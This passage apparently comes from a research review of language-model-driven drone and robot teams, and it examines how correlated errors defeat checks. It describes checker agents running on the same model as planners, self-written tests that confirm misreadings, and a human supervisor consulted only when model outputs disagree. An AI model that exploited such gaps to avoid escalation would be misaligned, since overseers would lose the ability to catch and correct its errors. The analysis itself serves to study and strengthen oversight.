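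In Mendoza and colleagues' simulation, a drone that overlooks a group of people reports the area as "clear". The search program then gives that area a lower priority, so the drones are less likely to return and correct the mistake. In one run, the language model treated two "clear" reports as evidence that people had moved on, cancelled an escort and ordered a search nearby. The decision was sensible, but the reports would have looked the same if the drones had missed people who were still there.

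A new observation can break this pattern, which is an advantage of comparing images after each action, as He and colleagues do. This comparison works only if the camera can see the relevant object. Adding a second camera at another angle would probably help more than running a second model on the same image.

A planner and a checker that use the same model can also make the same mistakes, even when the scene data are correct. Kaushik and colleagues describe the Revision Agent as independent, but it runs on the same model as the Decision Agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, and reads a summary by another agent that also uses that model. In the battery study, all six planners were copies of one model with different random seeds, so they could also share errors. A planner that writes its own checks can repeat a misreading in them. For example, if it misreads "drawer" as "cabinet", it may write a test that confirms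 the knives are in the cabinet.

Adding a human supervisor does not solve this if software decides when to consult them. In Li and colleagues' system, the central model and the robots' models all run on GPT-4o, and in the trials the system consulted the supervisor only when the models' outputs conflicted. If the models make the same mistake, their outputs agree and the system does not consult the supervisor.
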